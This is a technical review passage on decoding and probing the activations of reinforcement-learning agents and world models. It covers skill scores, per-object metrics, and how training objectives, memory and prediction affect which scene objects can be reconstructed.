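### Skill scores and scores for each object

The remedy for rare objects is to compare the decoder's error with the error of a guess that ignores the activations. The skill score is

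S = 1 − E[‖o − D(h)‖²] / E[‖o − ō‖²]

where ō is the average observation. The denominator is the total variance of the observations. For the best possible decoder, the numerator is the variance that the activations leave unexplained, so S is the share that they explain. In the example above, the hazard has a skill score of 1 − 0.0196/0.0196 = 0 and the goal has a score of 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 0.6. Subtracting the hazard's score from the goal's gives the goal–hazard difference.

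The score is also related to usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that if V contains linear predictors with bell-curve errors of a certain fixed width, V-information equals R² times the total variance. R², the share of variance that the best linear predictor explains, is the skill score of the best linear decoder.

Skill scores are a standard tool in weather forecasting. According to a guide to checking forecasts, published by the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, and forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather is easier to predict. The skill score depends on the reference. *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (Murphy, 1988) defines several scores that use different averages of past weather as the reference.

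One possible reference for a probe is an image with the same shade of grey at every pixel. If the room's outer walls never move, a decoder can beat this reference by learning where the walls are, without using the activations. Using a separate average for each pixel as the reference removes this advantage.

A good reference can be hard to beat. Mathieu and colleagues tested their video predictions only in moving areas, because still areas are trivial to predict. Even there, using the last frame as the prediction scored 28.6 for accuracy (higher is better), while their network trained with squared error scored 27.6, so the network had negative skill relative to that reference. A probe can also have negative skill on test data if its decoder has learned patterns that don't carry over to new levels.

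A skill score for the whole frame still gives small objects little weight, so each type of object needs its own. For a grid of symbols, the score for type k is

Sₖ = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if cell i holds type k and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the decoder's probability for that type, and ȳᵢ is how often the cell holds it. The sums run over all cells in all test frames. They must include cells without the object, because otherwise a decoder that predicted lava in every cell would get a perfect score for lava. For images, the simulator can often supply a mask that marks each object's pixels, and the researcher can train a decoder to predict the masks. Predicting masks also stops brightly coloured objects from counting for more than dull ones.

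Class-balanced accuracy is easier to interpret. The researcher calculates the share of each cell type that the decoder labels correctly, then averages these shares so that every type counts equally. Suppose a 7 × 7 view contains 30 floor cells, 14 wall cells, four lava cells and one goal cell. A decoder that gets every floor and wall cell right but labels the lava and the goal as floor has an ordinary accuracy of 44/49, or about 90%. Its class-balanced accuracy is 50%, since it gets two types completely right and two completely wrong.

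Class-balanced accuracy penalises false alarms only lightly. If a decoder labels every cell correctly except for five floor cells that it marks as lava, it scores about 96%, yet only four of the nine cells it marks as lava are lava. The researcher should also report what share of the cells marked as lava are correct.

### Weighting the loss by what matters to the agent

These scores correct the measurement, but a decoder can still neglect small or rare objects during training. Another approach is to weight the loss towards the parts of the image that affect the agent's behaviour.

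Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) took this approach in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an early study of Atari agents. To generate game scenes that would make an agent behave in a chosen way, such as scenes in which it expects a very low score, they trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames from each agent's play. An ordinary version mostly left out the ball in *Pong*, because the ball is tiny and its pixels barely affect the average error. In an 84 × 84 frame, the size the agents received, one wrong pixel adds at most 1/7,056, or 0.00014, to that average.

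They made two changes to the loss. The first multiplied the squared error at each pixel by a measure of how strongly the agent's output responds to that pixel. The second added a penalty for any difference between the agent's outputs on the original and the reconstructed frame:

‖A(o) − A(ô)‖²

where A is the agent's output, such as its estimated return for each action, and ô is the reconstruction. To test these changes, they let the agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

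| Frames the agent saw | *Pong* | *Atlantis* | *Q\*bert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Autoencoder with weighted pixels only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Autoencoder with both changes | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In *Pong*, the two changes together restored the agent's full score. In *Atlantis*, the agent already reached 88% of its original score with the ordinary reconstructions, so there was little room for improvement. In *Q\*bert*, even the best version reached less than half the original score, which suggests that the reconstructions still lacked something the agent needed. Having the agent play from reconstructions is a more demanding test than inspecting them by eye, because a frame that looks fine to a person may lack details the agent depends on.

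The generator of Rupprecht and colleagues uses its own encoder to compress each frame into a code of 100 dimensions. Its decoder never receives the agent's activations, so the generator is not a plain probe of hidden layers. The agent influenced the images only through the two changes to the loss. When the ball vanished from the images, it was missing from the autoencoder's code, but the agent could still see the ball well enough to score 14.

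Using the same loss for a real probe would make the argument circular. If the loss gives extra weight to whatever the agent responds to, sharp goals and blurry floors would partly reflect those weights, so the difference in sharpness would not be independent evidence of the agent's priorities.

The generated scenes did help to find a hazard that an agent had not learned to avoid. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then generated scenes in which the agent expected a low return. These scenes contained traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When the researchers moved the agent to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. This test was stronger evidence of the hazard than the generated scenes, because the generator had also learned from scenes with careful pedestrians,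 which may partly explain why it showed no near-collisions.

In a more recent study, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) weight pixels by direct experiment instead of by the agent's sensitivity to each pixel. They slide a blank patch across the image, measure how much the controller's action changes at each position, and give pixels where the change is large more weight in the reconstruction loss. Like Rupprecht and colleagues, they also penalise differences between the actions that the original and reconstructed images produce. They limit this penalty because giving it too much weight made the images worse after the actions had stopped improving. Their decoder is meant to help verify that a controller is safe. It generates camera images from the physical state, such as the position of a cart, so it provides no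 evidence about hidden layers either.

### Equal errors, different perception

Two networks can have the same reconstruction error and still differ greatly in how well they support recognition. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained pairs of autoencoders with the same design on photographs from ten categories. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct the images, while the other also learned to classify them from its internal code. The two could reach equal reconstruction errors on both training and test images, and the restored pictures looked equally good. But for a given error, the accuracy of classification from the code ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

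To find out why, Balestriero and LeCun split images into patterns of pixel variation and ranked the patterns by how much of the total variance each explained. A classifier trained on images that kept only the strongest patterns, which together explained 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy on a set of small photographs, while one trained on images that kept only the weakest, which explained 20%, reached 55%. The patterns that contributed most to the reconstruction error were therefore less useful for recognising objects. This mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with more complex scenes, finer categories and higher resolution.

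Similarly, suppose that each floor tile in the lava room is equally likely to have either of two shades, 0.6 apart in brightness. The variance of a tile's brightness is then 0.6²/4 = 0.09. If 8% of cells hold lava, an indicator that is 1 for lava and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. A linear autoencoder with too little room for both would reduce its error more by storing a tile's shade than by storing whether a cell holds lava, even though only the lava affects the reward.

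Balestriero and LeCun also found that autoencoders learn the strongest patterns first and the weakest ones exponentially more slowly. They studied networks trained on photographs, not decoders attached to frozen agents. If these decoders learn in the same order, stopping their training early would tend to leave small hazards out of the reconstructions before it affected walls and floors. The overall error could look nearly flat while the decoder was still learning to draw the lava, so it is safer to track the lava's own skill score and train until that score stops rising.

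## How training shapes what an agent's layers keep

Training on reward adjusts a layer only to improve the agent's outputs, which are its actions, its estimates of future reward and, in some agents, its predictions of what comes next. If two scenes call for the same outputs, training does not push the layer to give them different activations. In the lava room, an agent can lose the difference between the two floor colours without its outputs getting worse. But keeping the difference usually does no harm either, so a layer may keep some information the agent doesn't need. What it drops also depends on the network's architecture, the training data and whatever else the layer has to encode.

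### The least that an actor and a critic need

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) work out how little information a network needs to keep. Their ideal representation uses the fewest distinct internal states that still let the rest of the network perform as well as possible.

The example agent inspects parts on an assembly line. The part specifications and the number and order of parts vary by level. The agent observes the specifications, the parts on the line and the part being inspected, then accepts or rejects that part. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

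An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for all scenes in which it should accept the part and one for all scenes in which it should reject it. It discards the shape of the part and the rest of the line. An ideal critic keeps only the number of parts left, because a skilled agent gets every decision right and its return depends only on that number. The critic therefore discards whether the current part is defective. An agent that had to act on the critic's states alone could do no better than reject everything, which at least avoids ending the episode early. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally cannot give both the actor and the critic their ideal representation.

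To see how a probe would score these two representations, suppose the agent stands in the middle of a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be in any of six cells, three on each side. A decoder without activations would give each cell a value of 1/6, with an expected squared error of 6 × (1/6) × (5/6), or about 0.83. An ideal actor keeps only the direction of the goal. The best decoder then gives 1/3 to each of the three cells on the correct side, which lowers the error to 3 × (1/3) × (2/3), or about 0.67, for a skill score of only 0.2.

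An ideal critic keeps the distance to the goal but not its direction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the return is 1, 0.9 or 0.81, depending on how many steps away the goal is. The best decoder assigns 1/2 to each of the two cells at the right distance, for an error of 0.5 and a skill score of 0.4. The goal determines everything this actor does, yet the goal reconstructed from the actor's layer is spread faintly over several cells and scores lower than the critic's. An agent can therefore play perfectly even when its layer gives a poor reconstruction of the most important object in the scene.

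### Separate actors and critics in video games

Real networks move toward this ideal but fall well short of it. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, using PPO, a standard algorithm that trains an actor and a critic. In one version the actor and critic shared an encoder, and in the other each had its own. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the activations and four quantities. The table shows how each separate encoder differed from the shared one.

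| Information about | What it makes possible | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level | Identifying which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value | Predicting the return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
| The action | Working out which action came between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| The next step | Telling consecutive pairs of activations from non-consecutive ones | −96% | +324% |

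Most of these changes match the assembly-line example. The return depends on what remains in a particular level, so encoding the level helps a critic predict it. An actor that recognises its training levels can memorise what to do in each, which doesn't help it in new ones. The return at one step is also closely related to the return at the next, so a critic's activations change predictably. On the assembly line, by contrast, knowing that the actor should reject one part doesn't help predict what it should do with the next.

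The 37% increase in the actor's information about value is surprising because nothing trained the actor's encoder to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the agent's experience. The critic influences how the policy changes, and the new policy led the agent to observations that contained more information about value. The actor's encoder extracted about the same share of that information as the shared encoder did, 90.1% against 89.3%. The drop in information about the level did come from a change in the encoder, which extracted 52.3% of what was available, down from 65.2%. Researchers comparing two agents' reconstructions should therefore run both agents on the same observations. Otherwise, a difference in what the agents saw may look like a difference in what they keep.

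The 52.3% is also a reason not to take the ideal actor literally, since about half of the available information about the level survived in an encoder that had little use for it. These figures are estimates based on 4,096 time steps per measurement, and they don't identify objects. An encoder could represent a level's identity through its background colour or wall layout, and only a decoder or a probe for each feature would show which.

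Adding a second training objective to the actor also changed what information it kept. One objective, MICo, arranges activations so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. It raised the share of level information from 52.3% to 84.7% and lowered the share of action information from 99.9% to 87.5%. Another objective, based on predicting the game's dynamics, reduced the share of value information to 62.6%. The games were the same in each case, so a probe's results depend on how the agent was trained as well as on its task.

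### Which scenes get similar activations

The learning algorithm also affects what an agent's layers keep, even when two agents play equally well. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which derives its policy from its estimates of each action's value.

They distinguish two ways in which scenes can be equivalent. The simpler kind holds whenever two scenes call for the same action. The other kind covers scenes that call for different actions but become the same situation if those actions swap places. For example, in a room of two by two cells with a goal in one corner, the two cells next to the goal are mirror images of each other. The agent must step right from one and up from the other, but both are one step from the goal, and swapping "right" and "up" makes them the same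 situation.

Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO to find a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices, using networks with the same design up to their output layers. After training, the DQN produced similar activations for mirror-image positions, while PPO produced similar activations for positions with the same best action. These two kinds of pair overlapped little. Mirror images made up 2.4% of all pairs of positions and pairs with the same best action made up 30%, but only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also mirror images.

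DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data, so the researchers trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO. Deep SARSA grouped positions as DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference. In the PPO network, the actor and critic shared an encoder, and the actor evidently influenced it more than the critic did. The same pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and in *Pong*, though the DQN's grouping of mirror images was weaker in *Pong*.

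A decoder may still be able to tell the grouped positions apart. About 38% of the mirror-image pairs required different actions, and the DQN solved the maze, so its activations must have distinguished those positions. Cosine similarity, the measure used here, shows which differences are large within a layer, but a decoder can also pick up small ones.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) measured how far apart pairs of game frames were in each layer of a DQN and compared those distances with the distances between the raw images. In *Space Invaders* the correlation was 0.91 in the first layer and −0.16 in the last. In *Pong* it was 0.9 in the first layer, and the later layers resembled a hand-made list of the ball's and paddles' positions and the ball's velocity (correlations of 0.53 and 0.55). In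 the driving game *Enduro*, though, all four layers remained much alike, so this shift away from the image does not happen in every game.

### A triangle that the agent can or cannot control

The triangle experiment by Ivashkov and colleagues provides the most direct evidence from scene reconstructions, which none of the earlier measurements use. The experiment changed only what the available actions controlled.

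Their world model learns without reward. An encoder turns each image into activations z. A forward model predicts the next activations from the current ones and the action, and an inverse model works out the action a from two consecutive sets of activations. All three networks train together to minimise

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

where the hats mark predictions and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same activations and the forward model is always right. The second term rules this out, because the inverse model can do better than a constant guess only if the activations contain some trace of the action.

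Together, the two terms also train the agent to discard anything that moves at random. Encoding random movement makes the next activations harder to predict and doesn't help identify the action, so it increases the loss. Ordinary training on reward doesn't penalise keeping useless information, and this difference may be why the results are so clean.

Besides the two versions described earlier, the researchers tested one in which the actions controlled nothing. The triangle moved and turned in all three.

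| What the actions controlled | What the decoder drew |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same average picture for every frame |
| Position | A round blob in the right place |
| Position and rotation | A sharp triangle in the right place, pointing the right way |

With no actions to identify, the second term of the loss had no effect, and the encoder collapsed to the useless solution. The evidence is example pictures without error scores, but a related experiment with coloured dots provides numerical support. Its four scenes had two, four or six controllable coordinates, and in each scene the number of independent directions in which the activations varied matched the number of controllable coordinates. When a second dot moved at random, the encoder ignored it.

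This training would remove information about a dangerous object that moves on its own. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that later tasks need. They also found a milder effect in a task where a dot pushes a T-shaped block, so the actions move the block only through contact. A two-layer probe explained 0.988 of the variation in the dot's position but only 0.882 of the variation in the block's orientation. For a comparison model without the inverse term, the figures were 0.986 and 0.987.

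Reward training would favour encoding a wandering monster, because the monster affects which action is best. The triangle therefore shows that a training objective can determine which properties of an object the layers keep, but not that the needs of control determine this in reward-trained agents.

### Static scenery against moving objects

World models can also lose the moving parts of a scene while keeping the background. Karmann and colleagues studied this with LeWorldModel, which also predicts its own next activations but avoids the useless solution in a different way, by forcing the activations for different images to spread out in a bell curve. Features that stay the same throughout an episode suit this objective very well because they differ between episodes, which spreads the activations out, and are trivial to predict within an episode. A fast-moving ball also spreads the activations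 out but is harder to predict.

The researchers trained several encoders of the same design on *Pong*, froze them and probed them for the ball, the bats and the score display. The table gives the errors of their six-layer probes. A probe with an error of 1 does no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
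| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Ivashkov and colleagues' model | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel kept only the slowly changing score, and the model of Ivashkov and colleagues kept only the bats, which the actions control. A probe could recover the ball fairly well from an encoder with random weights but not from either of these trained encoders, so training had removed it. The encoders output 192 numbers and the game has only six coordinates apart from speeds, so lack of space cannot explain the loss. MotionJEPA, Karmann and colleagues' own model, kept the score, the bats and the ball. It is also trained to predict an encoding of the difference between consecutive frames.

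Part of the loss came from the strength chosen for the spreading term. Tuning it reduced LeWorldModel's errors to 0.163 for the ball and 0.018 for the bats, but helped much less in the other two games, which have more moving parts.

Karmann and colleagues also used reconstruction probes. They replaced the backgrounds of four control tasks with a wood texture, cropped differently in each episode, and trained image decoders on the frozen encoders of LeWorldModel and MotionJEPA. The LeWorldModel decoders often drew the static scenery but only weakly recovered the objects that mattered, which largely disappeared in two of the tasks. The MotionJEPA decoders showed moving objects more clearly and blurred the fine grain of the wood. The loss of objects also hurt planning in the block-pushing task, where LeWorldModel succeeded in 4.0% of attempts and MotionJEPA in 78.4%.

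Even the position of a task's target can become harder to recover in this way. In a task with a jointed arm, probes for the target's position had an average error of 0.052 on LeWorldModel and 0.046 on MotionJEPA, but 0.125 on an encoder trained to identify actions. This may be because the arm's actions never move the target, although probes on the same encoder also did badly at recovering the arm's own joints.

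These models show that an encoder can leave out an important object in favour of other content even when its training loss looks good. None of them learned from reward, so they don't show whether reward would have kept the object in the encoding.

### Useful information that reward failed to teach

One study of a reward-trained agent suggests that such protection can fail. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it and must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

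The agent was a recurrent network trained with PPO. The main version also had an auxiliary objective of predicting its position relative to where it started. Linear decoders trained on the agent's recurrent state could recover its position better than chance, even for moments 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

Without the auxiliary objective, the decoders no longer did better than chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Information about its position would apparently have helped the agent earn more reward, but reward alone did not lead it to encode that information in a form the decoders could read. A more flexible decoder might have found some trace of it, and the auxiliary objective might have improved performance in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that information missing from a layer can still be relevant to reward.

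### Biases unrelated to the task

Even before training, some features are easier to recover than others. In Karmann and colleagues' dinosaur game, lives are shown as hearts, and the agent loses one when it hits a cactus. With random weights, the probe errors were 0.004 for the colour of the sky, 0.031 for the number of hearts, 0.116 for the dinosaur, 0.535 for the clouds and 0.833 for the cactus. A researcher who probed only a trained network and found a high error for the cactus might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to neglect danger.

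Training can reverse which objects are easier to recover from a network's layers. In the researchers' golf game, the ball was almost impossible to recover when the weights were random, with an error of 0.989, compared with 0.296 for a rotating cross. Actions in the game move the ball, and in the model trained to identify those actions, the errors were 0.002 for the ball and 0.986 for the cross.

Networks also tend to learn easy features first. In LeWorldModel, the errors for the sky and the hearts fell to about 0.01 within roughly 10,000 training steps. Karmann and colleagues attribute the later loss of the dinosaur to suppression by slow features such as these. The order of learning that Balestriero and LeCun found in autoencoders would also disadvantage small objects. Agents trained on reward don't have to explain pixel variance, so the disadvantage may be weaker for them.

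It is unclear how much an object's size matters in itself. The sky differs from the cactus in size, but it also stays still and needs only one number to describe it. None of these studies varied an object's size while keeping its movement and role in the game the same. This would be a simple experiment in the lava room, where the researcher could draw the goal and the lava at several sizes without changing the rules.

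An agent's layers can also keep an object because it correlates with reward, even if it has no effect on reward. Cross and colleagues found a filter in the third layer of their *Enduro* network that responded to the score at the bottom of the screen. The score changes when a reward arrives but doesn't cause the reward. If a reconstruction showed the score sharply, that wouldn't mean the agent needs the score to drive.

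### Interpreting a missing object

If lava is missing from a skilled agent's reconstructions and the decoder is not the cause, the lava may have rarely affected the agent's best action, so training on reward did not push the layer to keep it. The layer may instead have kept only the conclusion, such as "turn left", and merged all the scenes that lead to it, as the ideal actor does in the corridor. The lava could also have mattered, but the reward signal was too weak to teach the network to encode it, or other features took up the layer's capacity. Only the first explanation implies that the lava was unimportant for reward.

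Comparing the agent with its untrained copy narrows the possible explanations for a low score. If the lava's skill score is 0.1 in both, training did not remove information about the lava but may have failed to add it. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, training removed that information, although the ball in *Pong* shows that this can happen for reasons unrelated to reward. Probing the actor's and the critic's branches separately also helps, because one may keep information that the other drops.

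To attribute the loss to reward, a researcher would have to keep the scenes the same and change only the reward, as Ivashkov and colleagues did with control. One group of agents could train with lava that ends the episode and another with harmless lava. The researcher would then record activations from both groups on the same observations, because agents that avoid lava see it from different places than agents that walk through it. Each group would need several agents, since two training runs can differ by chance. If the lava could be consistently recovered only from agents whose return it affected, reward would probably be the cause. But the agents could use information about the lava in an earlier layer and pass on only the chosen direction, so its absence from a later layer would not prove that the lava had no influence on their behaviour.

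## Decoding remembered, inferred and predicted scenes

Suppose the agent in the lava room sees only a few cells in front of it. It walks past some lava and turns away, yet a decoder attached to its recurrent state still draws the lava in the right place. The recurrent state may have stored the lava's position from earlier frames. The agent may instead have inferred it, for example because its training rooms always had lava next to the goal and the goal is still in view. If the network also predicts what will happen next, the decoder may draw a predicted scene that the agent has not reached.

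To tell memory, inference and prediction apart, researchers can change what the decoder has to reconstruct, and they can hide objects from the agent.

### Changing the target

Several decoders can be trained on the same activations, each to reconstruct a different target. Whatever the target, a good reconstruction could have a less interesting explanation.

| Target | What a good reconstruction suggests | What else could explain it |
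|---|---|---|
| Current frame | The state holds what the agent sees now | The state kept the previous frame, which looks almost the same |
| Earlier frame | The state holds something from the past | The scene has not changed since then |
| Map of the whole room | The state combines several views | The decoder fills in a typical layout |
| Next frame | The state holds a prediction | The decoder copies the current frame or works out the next one itself |

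One way to isolate memory is to train a second decoder on the current observation alone. If E_state is the error of the decoder that receives the recurrent state and E_view is the error of the decoder that receives only the current view, then

M = 1 − E_state / E_view

is a skill score with the current view as its reference. It is 0 if the recurrent state adds nothing to what the agent can see. Scoring only objects that are out of view makes the test stricter.

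Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, provide the numbers for such a comparison. In their mazes, an agent with a first-person view has to find coloured objects repeatedly. They trained several recurrent models on recordings of a scripted explorer, then trained probes to predict the wall layout and object positions. They scored only the second half of each episode, when the explorer had already seen most of the maze. The table's last row shows the best model, a version of Dreamer's world model.

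| What the probe received | Walls, 9 × 9 maze | Walls, 15 × 15 maze | Object error, 9 × 9 | Object error, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current view | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Recurrent state | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |

For objects in the small maze, the recurrent state has a skill score of 0.74 relative to a constant guess and 0.64 relative to the current view. In the large maze, the two scores are 0.48 and 0.40. The state adds less than two percentage points for the walls of the large maze, perhaps because the layout has 225 cells, while the positions of six objects need only 12 coordinates. The probes received the explorer's position and direction as inputs, so an accurate map does not show that the model encoded the explorer's location.

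Some of the missing information would have been useful. When Pasukonis and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to also predict object positions, its average score in the 11 × 11 maze rose from 31.4 to 44.5. Agents' memory has since improved, and the agent in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) beat the human score in mazes of up to 13 × 13.

Averaging over a whole episode can hide the effect of memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) decodes the next state from an agent's memory and its chosen action. Movement along the corridors is the same in every version of the environment, so errors averaged over all states were at most 5% for every agent, including one without memory. At a fork where the versions differ, the decoder for one recurrent agent was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state. For the agent without memory,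 the decoder did no better than that guess.

Scoring a decoded picture against the wrong target can also make memory look like error. At each step, the memory in *CORA* fades its existing contents to 95% of their strength and adds the new observation, so an observation from ten steps ago still has about 60% of its original strength. The memory follows fixed algebraic rules, so it can be decoded without training a network. The decoded pictures matched 78.5% of the pixels in the current view, and most of the mismatches were shadows of earlier observations. These shadows count as errors when the target is the current view, but they accurately show that the memory still holds those observations.

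### Early examples with hidden traffic and blind agents

In an early case, a decoder reconstructed things that the traffic-light agent of Suau and colleagues could not see. The agent sees cars only near the crossing, and a car that drives round the longest loop reappears after 32 time steps. The network's memory component needs as few as four bits of input per step, which indicate whether cars occupy the last two positions on each road.

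The decoder received this memory and an encoding of the current view. Drawing the hidden cars correctly requires a memory of when each car left and an estimate of how far it has driven since. Either the agent's network or the decoder could have computed that estimate. The evidence is example images and a video, with no error score. A decoder given only the crossing would be a useful comparison, since it could still draw typical traffic.

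In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement, and their reward depended on progress towards the goal. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited. Because the agents could not see walls, any wall in a reconstruction had to come from memory or inference.

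The researchers froze the agents and trained a decoder to turn the 3,072 numbers in an agent's memory at the end of an episode into a floor plan of 96 × 96 cells. The decoder had to mark which cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were free to walk on. They scored each plan by dividing the number of cells free in both the true and decoded plans by the number free in either. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for agents with random weights, so learning to navigate had made the floor plan easier to recover.

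Some of the map was inferred. When an agent had walked along one wall of a corridor, the decoder often drew the opposite wall too. Wijmans and colleagues note that this also requires knowledge of how buildings are usually laid out. The decoder had trained on floor plans, so that knowledge may come from the decoder rather than the agent. Collisions give better evidence that the agent itself makes inferences. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier applied to their memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes.

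Other decoders estimated the agent's past and future positions. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, against 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory of a different episode. The decoders also beat this baseline for positions ten steps ahead, but not for positions much further ahead. Their errors were largest when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues argue that an agent trained to be quick would not have taken a path if it had known that it would have to turn back. A decoder can therefore correctly identify where the agent expects to go even when the agent ends up elsewhere.

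The agents' memories also seemed to retain more information about the parts of a route that mattered for reaching the goal. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one detour that roughly formed a loop, and the decoders recovered positions on detours less accurately than other positions. The comparison may exaggerate this difference, because the researchers divided each error by the distance between the past and present positions, which tends to be smaller after a loop.

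The researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent of the same design and trained the second agent to repeat the journey. Path efficiency, which compares the shortest possible path with the path taken, was 62.9% for the first agent and 85.0% for the second. Memories from untrained agents helped no more than empty ones. The trained agents' memories therefore contained information about the house that the second agent could use, although it had been trained to do so.

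With a depth camera, a trained agent had a lower floor-plan score than an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%) but higher class-balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can look around may have less reason to store a detailed map. Poor reconstructions from its memory would then be weak evidence that it perceives the room poorly.

### Objects that persist and objects that fade

More recent agents learn to predict their own future encodings, which may help them retain information about objects. Bredis and colleagues compared their NE-Dreamer with the standard Dreamer and with R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder and learns to match its state to the encoding of the current frame. All three had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps on tasks that require memory of several rooms.

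In reconstructions from NE-Dreamer's states, the relevant objects and the layout of the room stay recognisable from frame to frame. With the other two agents, an object may appear in one frame and fade by the next, even though the scene has not changed. This happens even with the standard Dreamer, whose training rewards accurate reconstruction. NE-Dreamer also scored much higher on the tasks, but it lost most of this advantage when the researchers trained it to match the current encoding instead of predicting the next one.

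The evidence for fading is a single figure of selected frames with the objects circled. The paper reports neither how often objects fade nor an error score for them. The decoders also reconstruct the current frame, so an object that fades while still in view suggests a problem with encoding what the agent sees, not necessarily with memory. Bredis and colleagues conclude that NE-Dreamer's representations prioritise lasting structure that matters for decisions, but the frames are not enough to establish this. Plotting each object's skill score against the time since it was last visible would test the claim about memory directly.

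### Scenes that the network predicts

A decoder trained to draw the next frame may learn the rules of the environment and make the prediction itself. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) avoid much of this problem by reusing a decoder that the network already has. They trained a recurrent network on the Game of Life, in which fixed rules determine which cells of a grid live or die at each step. The network received the first grid and learned to output a later one, with a decoder as its last stage. After training, the researchers applied this decoder to the network's intermediate states. The decoder had never been trained to draw the correct intermediate grids, so any correct ones it drew probably came from the network's own calculation.

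The researchers counted a decoded grid as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate grid. For networks that predicted three steps ahead, the average score was 0.99, where 1 means that every intermediate grid appeared. These networks had also been trained to reconstruct the first grid, which encouraged an encoding that the decoder could read. Without this reconstruction training, the score fell to 0.56. Both figures are somewhat generous because they include only networks that predicted the final grid with 99% accuracy, and because the researchers used the better of two decoders for each network, one of which was also trained to make its output look like real grids.

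The technique did not work on a larger network trained on chess. That network may not represent future positions, or it may represent them in a form the decoder cannot read. A negative result is therefore less informative when the decoder is reused, although reuse does make a positive result more convincing.

Predictions can also lose some properties of an object while keeping others. *StarWM* tests this with a coloured shape in front of random video frames. Actions change its colour, shape and size, while its position jumps at random. Probes read these properties from a world model's state just after it receives a frame, and again after it imagines 15 further steps without new frames. The environment's rules determine what the imagined actions should have produced, so the probes' readings can be checked against it.

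| Property | Dreamer, after seeing the frame | Dreamer, after 15 imagined steps | StarWM, after seeing the frame | StarWM, after 15 imagined steps | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 25% |
| Shape | 69.4% | 29.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 25% |
| Size | 98.9% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 33% |

Dreamer's imagined object kept its colour but almost completely lost its shape. The probes here are classifiers, so they show which properties survive but not what a reconstructed scene would look like. An image decoder might well produce a blob of the right colour, which a viewer could easily mistake for a correctly remembered object.

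StarWM encoded little of the object's position when it was random, while Dreamer encoded it precisely. When the object moved predictably, StarWM retained its position through all 15 imagined steps. StarWM was less reliable at encoding a second object that, much like lava, stayed still and did not respond to actions. A probe explained 80% of the variation in that object's position when the background frames were random, but only 13% when the background was a video played in order. Like the object, the video is consistent over time, and the model encoded less of the object when the video was present. A version of StarWM that also learns from reward did better on control tasks with this problem.

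### When a decoded map is a belief or a plan

Calling a map decoded from memory the agent's belief about the room, or a decoded future its plan, claims more than the decoder has shown. Much of the map's detail may come from what the decoder learned about typical rooms during training. A future position may be predictable simply because the agent tends to keep walking in the same direction.

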